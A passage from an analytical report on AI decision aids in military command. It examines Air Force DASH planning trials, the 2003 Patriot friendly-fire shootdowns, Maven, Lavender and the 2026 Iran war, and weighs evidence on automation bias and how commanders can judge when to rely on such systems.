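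The best reply to Wood is that experience gives little foresight in conditions nobody has met. The Amidar agent played well until the researchers changed details of its board, and the Air Force's experimental program did badly when the sensor was overhead. A handler who had worked with either one only in familiar conditions would have wrongly predicted success, and long experience would have made her more confident. Wood accepts that AI systems can surprise their users in new situations and expects the handler to recognise when this is likely. But to do so, she has to know which changes matter to the particular system, since snow may ruin one detector's performance and be irrelevant to another's.

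Someone who knows what causes a system's behavior can predict failures that experience with the system hasn't revealed. An engineer who knew the Air Force program's training images could have foreseen its trouble, but that knowledge would have come from the training data, not from an explanation the software produced. An explanation that merely sounded right would have given the handler another reason to trust the program.

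Handlers can gain some of this knowledge if their training deliberately includes failures. Instructors can change the sensor angle, remove data, add decoys and repaint vehicles until the system fails, much as Druce's team did with Amidar, and then use its explanations to help choose what to change next. They cannot try everything, and an enemy will look for the conditions they missed. When those conditions arise in war, the system's explanation will probably look as convincing as usual, so the staff will need evidence from outside the system, such as another sensor, a human source or a comparison with other systems.

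## What have military trials of human-machine teams found?

In trials, AI tools have made military planning much faster, but there is little public evidence that crews using them make better plans. The US Air Force has run a series of these trials, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in Las Vegas. In each two-week trial, software developers build planning tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during combat, try them on simulated problems.

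### DASH 1: the same crews, without software and then with it

The April 2025 trial covered decisions about which actions are possible and desirable, such as striking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one. American and Canadian crews worked through a combat scenario without software, then similar scenarios with it. SIGNAL Media's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports the Air Force's initial finding that the teams' average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, and its error rate was "on par with human error".

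Every crew worked without the software first, so some of the gain in speed may have come from practice. The Air Force could have checked this by having half the crews start with the software. Of these results, only decision time describes people and software working together. The number of valid solutions and the error rate describe the software's output alone, so they don't show how many of its errors the crews would have caught.

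### DASH 2: ten plans in eight seconds

In summer 2025, six company teams and one military team built tools to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the Air Force's battle management programme, later told reporters that the software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while a human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But he said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that included a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

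The US Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), sounds more favourable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

Both statements can be true, because human plans fail too and Claude did not claim that human plans were better. In one case in the official account, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Suppose the software and the staff were both right 70 per cent of the time. About three of the software's ten plans would be bad, compared with about one of the staff's three, so a general reviewing the software's plans would still see several that could not work. This is only one possible explanation, because neither account gives the human error rate. Claude and the department may also have had different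 tools in mind.

The speed gain depends on what is counted. Breaking Defense calculated that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. The software delivered its whole batch 120 times faster than the staff delivered theirs. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain at 16-fold (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*).

For a commander, the time needed to check the plans may matter more than any of these figures. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each plan would need over 100 hours to check one tool's output. The tools ranked their plans, so she could check only the top few for each problem. She would then need to know how often the top-ranked plans fail, which could be quite different from the failure rate across all 6,000.

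The infrared error is fairly predictable once someone has found it. An officer who knows that the software ignores cloud can check its choice of sensor on cloudy days. Claude thought developers could fix such errors if they had more than two weeks.

### DASH 3: 97 per cent against 48 per cent

In the third trial, in September 2025, the software drafted full courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel faced problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Deb Henley, a public affairs official for the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing, reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software was up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods, and that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People working without the software typically took about 19 minutes,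 and only 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

This comparison is between the best of several systems and typical human performance. Picking the best system after the trial exaggerates how good it is, because the winner has usually also been lucky. For example, if seven equally good systems each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 85 per cent chance of being viable, the top system would average about 93 per cent. Such luck is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap, but the trial conditions might explain much of it.

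Ohlund described those conditions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance, and people often forgot or misremembered the details. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that the group also included senior operators.

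The company with the best system had standardised the figures, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97 per cent therefore partly reflects the work of the company's staff. A headquarters would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed, which in a war could be every day. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

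Henley does not say who judged whether a plan was viable, how they did it or how many scenarios they used. If the judges knew which plans came from the software, their expectations could have influenced the scores. The number of scenarios matters because 29 viable plans out of 30 and 2,910 out of 3,000 both come to about 97 per cent. With only 30 independent plans, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 83 per cent.

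Ohlund also said that his team observed no hallucinations. That is reassuring only if the team checked many outputs. A system that hallucinates in 3 per cent of its outputs would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing 100 outputs with no hallucinations.

The simulation did not fully model weather, which had caused the errors Claude described two months earlier. Instead, the people running the trial announced the weather's effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The result therefore doesn't show whether the developers had fixed the infrared problem.

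Even if the 97 per cent figure is accurate, it is only a known error rate, the weakest kind of predictability. A commander cannot tell from it which plans are bad, or how much worse the system would do with untidy data.

The 48 per cent also makes checking look less useful than it probably is. Under the rule from Bansal and colleagues, with the payoffs used earlier, staff who are right only 48 per cent of the time should accept any plan that has at least a 44 per cent chance of being right. But the rule treats checking as solving the whole problem again. An officer who could not have written a good plan in 19 minutes may still notice within seconds that a plan uses the wrong sensor. The Air Force could measure this by mixing faulty plans in with good ones and counting how many the crews reject.

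Henley's figures don't include a success rate for crews using the software. One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. That suggests crews would edit the plans before using them, which could correct errors or introduce new ones.

### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger trial called MASH, which combined the tasks from the three earlier trials. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the available weapons, and a third planned the supporting aircraft and other forces. Different companies built the tools, and government software passed data between them. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could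 now do five or six. His team had also gained a week's practice, so his comparison has the same weakness as DASH 1.

Errors can accumulate when one tool uses another's output. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the final result will be right about 91 per cent of the time. Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps on the Air Force's list for producing a plan ready to execute. Under the same assumptions, all 13 would be right 67 per cent of the time. People might catch some of these errors between steps, but the more often they stop to check, the less time the software saves.

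The developers also changed their tools during the trial. They sat behind the operators and responded quickly to criticism, and a research leader reported that the plans improved noticeably in the second week. This is a good way to improve software quickly, but it means a crew's knowledge of a tool's weaknesses could be out of date within a day.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). He mentioned faster decisions but gave no accuracy figure.

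Another DASH trial followed in July 2026. Crews did baseline runs and then runs with the companies' tools, while researchers collected data on the crews' workload. This design could show what people and software achieve together, but Henley's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports no figures for viability or accuracy. Ohlund wants future trials to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those would be more like war, but viability would be harder to score because experts may disagree about which plans are good.

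### Army planning aids

The US Army tried a similar comparison years earlier at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Two teams, each of eight majors and lieutenant colonels, did the planning work of a brigade headquarters. One worked by hand, and the other used a set of software tools that included a planning aid called CADET. The experimenters wanted to know whether the software would make officers less creative. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) reports no evidence that it encouraged formulaic planning, and suggests that such tools could help officers explore unconventional plans. But only one team used each method, so any difference between the teams could have come from the officers rather than the tools.

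Software can now produce alternative courses of action during a ground battle as well as before it. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) found that parallel computing made a full analysis fast enough for decision-makers in some scenarios. It does not settle how the commander and the system should interact, which testing the software alone cannot show.

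### Does the team beat its stronger member?

Research outside the armed forces gives some idea of how well people and software work together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people, the AI and the two together performed. The participants included doctors, students and online workers.

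To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much the scores usually vary. A positive value means the combination did better. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI would do better than about 74 per cent of people without it.

| Combination compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
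| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

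AI usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would fit the West Point experiment, in which the cadets were better than civilians at both identifying aircraft and resisting wrong advice.

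The crews in DASH 3 were in a similar position to the people judging hotel reviews. If they had edited the best system's plans, they would probably have done better than 48 per cent but worse than 97 per cent. Crews working on familiar problems with their usual data might have outperformed the system, and the combination could then have done better than either alone.

This is a weak argument for removing the crews. Comparing a team with whichever does better alone, people or software, is right only if a force is free to let the software decide alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, it makes sense to compare human-AI teams with people alone, and AI helped substantially by that measure. A viability score also leaves out much of what a commander has to decide, such as whether an attack is worth the expected civilian deaths.

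The results also suggest that AI may be more useful for drafting plans, which involves creating content, than for picking one of ten plans, which is a choice between fixed options. Results were significantly better for creative tasks than for choices. But the evidence for a gain in creative tasks is weak, since it rests on 34 results and their average was not significantly different from zero.

Giving people and AI separate parts of a task might help too. Only three of the experiments assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. The Air Force is trying a version of this approach by dividing command into small functions and building a tool for each.

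On average, neither showing the AI's confidence nor providing explanations made a significant difference. This counts somewhat against the invented system P, whose users depend on its flags. But an average over many systems doesn't show what happens when the AI's confidence is highly informative, and *Beyond Accuracy* found a clear benefit in that case.

The averages poorly predict how any particular staff would perform because results varied enormously between experiments. The experiments also used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. A stronger system would raise the combined score in many tasks, but it would also outperform the human more often, and combinations lost most when the AI was the better partner.

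### When advice slows the decision

AI advice can also make people slower. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts discussed a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how the system worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts at the table, so the AI gave them one more opinion to consider.

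Nobody measured how long the experts spent on their questions. The assistant was hypothetical, so they had no record of its performance to consult, and their questions were reasonable for people new to a system. In a blockade that lasts for weeks, spending an hour on such questions might improve the decision with little harm from the delay. A crew facing an incoming missile would not have time for them, so it would have to ask them before the war.

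The War Zone mentions an earlier DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could do anything, because he was convinced it would endanger him.

Long lists of options can also cause delay because someone has to read them and decide what matters, though they can remind a staff of something it has forgotten. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan Strait game in December 2024 in which a human team and an AI each played the US National Security Council. The AI offered recommendations on nearly every aspect of the crisis, including evacuation and public communications, while the people concentrated on what seemed most urgent. The AI also played more defensively, whereas the people tried to show that they were willing to confront China. The institute had concerns about the AI's reliability and called for more such games.

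Chivvis and Kavanagh also warn of the opposite danger, that a group might defer to the AI because its members think it knows everything. One of their experts compared this to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that experience with a system before a crisis could determine whether it helps or harms. In DASH 3, many operators were sceptical at first but came to trust the tools as they used them. That trust would be useful in a crisis if the operators had also learned which plans to reject, but Henley does not report whether they did.

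## What happened when such systems were used in war?

In war, people have acted on wrong answers from software and killed their own side's airmen. The evidence is much better for some cases than for others. Official inquiries examined the American Patriot missile system after it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Most public knowledge of Lavender, an Israeli system, comes from unnamed officers. The evidence about AI in the 2026 war with Iran is mainly target counts and short official statements.

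### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies them by fixed rules. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq its main task was to shoot down ballistic missiles. Batteries could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew near the border between Iraq and Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The crew had seen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

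The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, so they were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. The Tornado's transponder should have shown that the aircraft was friendly by answering a coded radio query, but it did not reply. It had probably lost power without the airmen knowing. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

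Patriot's trainers had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had spent little time on false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder. Its investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but faulted the rules themselves.

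The second shootdown came after commanders had added a safeguard. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the incident in *Patriot Wars*. Commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. He did not know, or had forgotten, that a ready launcher would fire by itself in automatic mode. The system launched an interceptor at the false track, and it hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

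The official summary contains less about the software. According to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of a news report on the inquiry, two batteries reported an incoming missile and soldiers violated the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

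Only the Tornado case fits the definition of decision support, because a crew considered the software's classification and chose to fire. In the F/A-18 case, the officer made the decisive choice without realising it. The standby setting was supposed to give people control, but it did so only if they remembered which mode the software was in.

### A good record and a bad one

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage.

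However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and 9 true ones, and a crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong 82 per cent of the time. The real system was much more accurate, shooting down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But nearly one in five of the 11 engagements Hawley counts was against a friendly aircraft, so a commander who knew only the error rate per sortie would have wrongly thought the system almost perfect.

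Because Patriot's rules were fixed, investigators could trace the Tornado's misclassification to criteria that were too broad, but the fixed rules did not help the crew foresee the error. Hawley explains that engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air may be full of friendly aircraft and the risk of misidentification is much greater. Because its rules were written for a different setting, Patriot suffered from distribution shift, as a trained classifier can.

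Some specialists foresaw Patriot's failures, but the Army had taught its crews to trust the system. Hawley had argued against the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which acknowledged that too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the identification system had never been properly fixed, even though many exercises had revealed its poor performance. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as one of four cases for its theory that military accidents can begin with the way armed forces buy and develop software.

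After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. Getting that permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. In Hawley's view, this took Patriot out of the fight and did no harm only because Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. The Army later trained operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

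### Maven before the war with Iran

Maven's first users trusted it far less than the Patriot crews trusted their system. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes how US special operators in Somalia found the software useless on drone video in 2017 and disconnected it. They later found some use for it, though more than half its detections were still wrong. In one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

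When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, Manson recalls in the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The XVIII Airborne Corps, which was helping Ukraine find Russian forces, obtained more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight. Images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv became training data. By May the corps was regularly passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, a term it chose to avoid calling them targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest.

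The best-known accuracy figures date from 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, gives a success rate of about 60 per cent for Maven in tests and 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data came mostly from deserts, and it did worse in other terrain. In August 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, gave Maven a "C" and welcomed anything that performed better (AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*).

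These figures do not show how accurate Maven was in 2026. According to Cogbill, the corps tests and adjusts its algorithms every 90 days, which would allow about six more rounds before the war with Iran. But retraining does not remove the underlying problem. In May 2026, Manson was still warning that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another (GZERO Media, 2026).

Soldiers had good reasons to use a detector that was less accurate than they were. Suppose Maven marks 1,000 objects and labels 600 correctly. Suppose also that analysts then check each label without being influenced by the software's answer, and are right 84 per cent of the time. The table shows how much their checking improves the list the staff passes on.

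| What the analysts do | Objects passed on | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every label | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Check every label independently | 568 | 504 | 64 | 11% |
| Check, but catch only half the wrong labels | 704 | 504 | 200 | 28% |

With independent checking, the final list is more accurate than either the software or the analysts alone, although it loses 96 genuine targets. The software saves the analysts from searching through empty landscape. This benefit shrinks quickly if people stop rejecting labels and start to defer to the software.

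Speed was another attraction. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a US lobby group, says that passing on targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes under a minute. According to Army Times, the corps wanted a small team to be able to examine 1,000 targets an hour. One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each target. If all 20 people in the corps's targeting cell shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target.

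Manson quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have been rubber-stamping the labels, or may have been a skilled analyst working through a set of obvious tanks. The quotation isn't enough to tell which, because it doesn't include how many labels were wrong or how many of those the officer caught.

### Lavender in Gaza

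Lavender is an Israeli system that uses AI to link Palestinian men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A companion system called the Gospel recommends buildings to bomb. The Israeli air force had run out of targets in earlier wars in Gaza, and these systems produced many more.

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published in April 2024. According to them, Lavender listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent had links to militant groups. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

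If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. This is not an estimate of how many people were killed by mistake, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The rate is also uncertain. If it came from a sample of 300 names, for example, the whole list could plausibly contain anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000 errors.

Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, which twenty analysts working eight hours a day could finish in less than two days. At ten minutes a name, the same analysts would need 39 days, and at an hour a name, about 231 days. An army at war might reasonably consider an hour a name impractical. But ten minutes a name looks feasible in a war that lasted many months, so the length of the list alone does not explain 20-second reviews.

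A longer review would also need to check more than whether the target is male, because that catches an error only when the software has identified a woman as a target. If that happened with 5 per cent of the wrong names, this check would remove 185 of them and leave more than 3,500.

The size of the list also depended on how "militant" was defined. One officer said that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. An accuracy rate measured on a sample under one definition might not hold under a broader one, even if the software worked as before.

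The Israeli military disputes this account. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it had approved for attack. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently, and that its procedures require assessing the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

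The two sides contradict each other about what the list was for. They conflict less directly about the reviews, because the military described its rules while the officers described what they did, and hurried staff can break rules. Six accounts are not enough to establish how common 20-second reviews were, and officers may not have followed the procedures the military described. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would be much better evidence.

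### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Manson cites Central Command figures of 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, about 6,000 within ten days and 7,800 by her interview in late March.

A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not measure how long an officer had to consider each one, because many staffs can work in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets months earlier. Review time matters most for targets that move or that nobody selected in advance, which the military calls dynamic targets. Central Command does not list these separately in its totals.

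Officials have confirmed that AI played some part. Central Command's commander said publicly that AI tools had cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. Its spokesperson told Manson that the command used a variety of AI tools to help generate points of interest. These statements show that software helped bring possible targets to people's attention, but not how often the software was right or how often people rejected its suggestions.

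More specific claims rest on unnamed sources. *America's Maven AI system fails to deliver in Iran*, an article by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes a Washington Post report in which three people familiar with Maven said that it provided real-time targeting and helped prioritize targets. TASS also says that Maven integrates Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, was then in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

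Claude's part is less clear. Manson reported that both Maven and Claude supported the operations, but that language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets in images. That could mean summarising reports or drafting documents, or it could include ranking targets. These uses carry different risks, because an error in a summary may mislead an officer about one target, while a bad ranking can change which of several hundred targets she sees first.

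Neither Manson's interview nor Kraus's review cites an investigation that traced a mistaken strike in Iran to AI. A wrong target would not prove that AI was responsible, because the cause could also be an old map, an outdated no-strike list, a faulty weapon or a human error. Kraus describes a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians and did not involve Maven. One member of the Maven team claimed that earlier use of AI on drone video would have saved them. That is as hard to test as the claim that AI caused a mistaken strike in Iran.

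To find out whether AI contributed to a mistaken strike, investigators would need to know which system first nominated the target, what confidence and rank it gave, what other evidence the staff saw, and whether a person had tried to check the nomination. Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser who studies AI, said he was "really not sure" how the military was using AI in Iran.

### Why do wartime accounts differ from the experiments?

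Accounts from Gaza and Ukraine describe officers approving the machine's suggestions within seconds, while most of the soldiers and cadets in experiments resisted wrong advice. There were exceptions in both settings. In the field, special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven, and the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing on their own authority. In the laboratory, civilians with less than three seconds to respond often followed wrong cues.

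The Israeli experiments and the reports about Lavender also measure different things, because an officer can be warier of a machine than of a human source and still approve nearly everything the machine suggests.

*Orders and training* are the best-supported cause of over-reliance, at least for Patriot. The Ministry of Defence, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all found that the Army had taught crews to trust the system. The Lavender officers similarly described blanket permission and commanders who demanded more targets, though the Israeli military disputes much of what they said. In the experiments, nobody ordered participants to accept the machine's advice. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* treats organisations as a source of automation bias, along with users and technical design.

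Lack of time probably contributes, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the West Point cadets had less time than the Patriot crew and still seldom followed wrong advice. The cadets could see part of each aircraft, while the Patriot crew had a symbol on a screen, no reply from the transponder and poor contact with headquarters. Extra time helps only if people have other evidence to consult. An officer with 20 seconds and a name is in a similar position to the Patriot crew, since he cannot see whether a man belongs to Hamas.

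The evidence that a high volume of cases leads to over-reliance is weaker. An officer overwhelmed by hundreds of suggestions could plausibly check each one less carefully, and the officer who kept pressing "Accept" may be an example. But the experiments with soldiers did not test how reliance changes over hundreds of cases. Having too few cases can also make people inattentive. Patriot crews over-relied on their system even though they had almost nothing to do most of the time. An Army general described their work to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

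Some officers who appear to rubber-stamp may be following policy. If commanders decide that a list with 10 per cent errors is good enough, an officer who approves names quickly is applying their standard, whether or not he trusts the machine. Suppose a careful analyst would be right 95 per cent of the time and checking takes the same 0.2 points of effort as before. Under the rule from Bansal and colleagues, accepting a 90 per cent reliable answer unchecked is then worthwhile only if a wrong decision loses no more than three times what a right one gains. Few people would put the loss from a mistaken killing that low. The evidence that Israeli commanders set such a standard comes from the unnamed officers.

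Familiarity with a system may also matter. Hawley found that long periods of success made Patriot operators complacent, which agrees with the earlier review by Lyell and Coiera. Most participants in the experiments were new to the system they were judging and had no such record to reassure them. However, being familiar with a system is different from being skilled at using it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people while relying more on the automatic mode. For Maven, the Army planned an eight-hour operator course in 2026, according to its article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. Operators may be able to learn the controls in that time, but they probably can't learn where the detector fails.

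The accounts also differ in reliability. Officers who speak to journalists may be the ones most troubled by the practice, and armed forces have reasons to overstate how closely their staff follow the rules. Participants in an experiment know that nobody will die and that researchers are watching, so they may behave differently than they would in war. Only the Patriot inquiries had wreckage, recorded data and witness statements from both sides, so the link between training and over-reliance is much better established in the Patriot cases than in Gaza or Iran.

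## How can a commander decide when to rely on a system?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to trust its software. A commander can do better by settling most of that question before the battle. Researchers and officers have proposed basing the decision on the kind of task, limits set in advance, agreement between systems, and the system's track record. All of these methods work best when someone can later check whether the system was right, which is hardest for the plans and predictions that commanders most want help with.

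### Puzzles and mysteries

Past reliability is a better guide for some tasks than for others. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that people can often get closer to with more data and computing power, whereas a mystery has no objectively correct solution.

Whether a vehicle is a launcher is a puzzle. An analyst can in principle check the detector's label, and engineers can retrain the detector if it was wrong. What the enemy commander intends, or which of three plans is best, is a mystery. Even the outcome may not settle it, because the best available plan may fail and a plan based on a coincidence in the data may succeed.

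The line between the two is less sharp than Pfaff suggests, because a staff can turn many questions about the enemy into puzzles by adding a date. The staff may never learn for certain whether the enemy intends to attack, but it can find out by Saturday whether his tanks crossed the river by Friday. If a system makes 100 such forecasts with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 should come true. The enemy's reactions complicate the count, since he may cancel an attack when he sees the defenders reinforce the river. The record also cannot show whether a plan the commander rejected would have worked better.

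In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay look instead at the data and the aim. They argue that machines may be able to replace human decision-makers where the problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful, but that these conditions are rare in war. People still have to decide which data to collect, which predictions to ask for and what to do with them. Goldfarb and Lindsay also warn that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem. The table applies these ideas to three tasks.

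| Task | Clear aim? | Plentiful data? | Can the enemy change the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a brigade's fuel use | Yes | Yes, from exercises and past operations | Only a little, for example by forcing it to move more |
| Detecting launchers | Yes | Often not | Yes, with decoys and camouflage |
| Planning an attack | Only partly | No, since few past battles are comparable | Yes, in almost every respect |

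"Rare" may be too strong for military work as a whole, much of which is supply, maintenance and scheduling. But the warning about the enemy means that a targeting system's success can make its good record out of date. As a detector finds more launchers, the enemy has more reason to learn how to fool it.

### Can fit be measured?

For mysteries, Pfaff would ask whether the whole team of people, software and data fits its environment. He divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is how well the team detects relevant information and presents it clearly, without excessive effort. Inferential fit is how well it produces plausible explanations that suit the situation and guide action. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether the team revises its understanding in response to feedback. Commanders and staffs would assess all three in every decision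 cycle and watch for signs that the team's understanding no longer matched events.

Pfaff gives no scale, test or pass mark for fit, so a commander could not tell from his account whether her headquarters' fit has improved since last month. She could measure some of it in an exercise, where the umpires know the true situation. To measure representational fit, the umpires could count how many enemy units appear on the staff's map and record how late each one appears. To measure adaptive fit, they could secretly move an enemy brigade and time how long the staff take to change their estimate.

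Inferential fit is harder to measure because a false explanation can also be plausible and coherent, as language models' stated reasons often are. Scoring dated forecasts would be a firmer test, but the scores would measure how the team performed against an enemy played by the umpires, which may be more predictable than a real enemy.

Pfaff compares trust in a system to trust in one's own senses, and says that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. That standard is reasonable for a search in which most failures waste an hour, but poor for a river crossing that could destroy a battalion or a strike that could kill a family.

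His case for judging the whole team is stronger than his account of how to do it. He cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who warn that people may stop watching a reliable system. A test of the software alone would miss this danger.

### Limits set before the battle

A commander can also decide in advance where, when and for what her staff may use a system. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a framework for doing so. The framework lists ten concerns, four about a system's scope, three about its data and three about the people who use it. Each concern is phrased as a question in the table, with examples mostly from the paper.

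| Concern | Question for the commander | Example of trouble |
|---|---|---|
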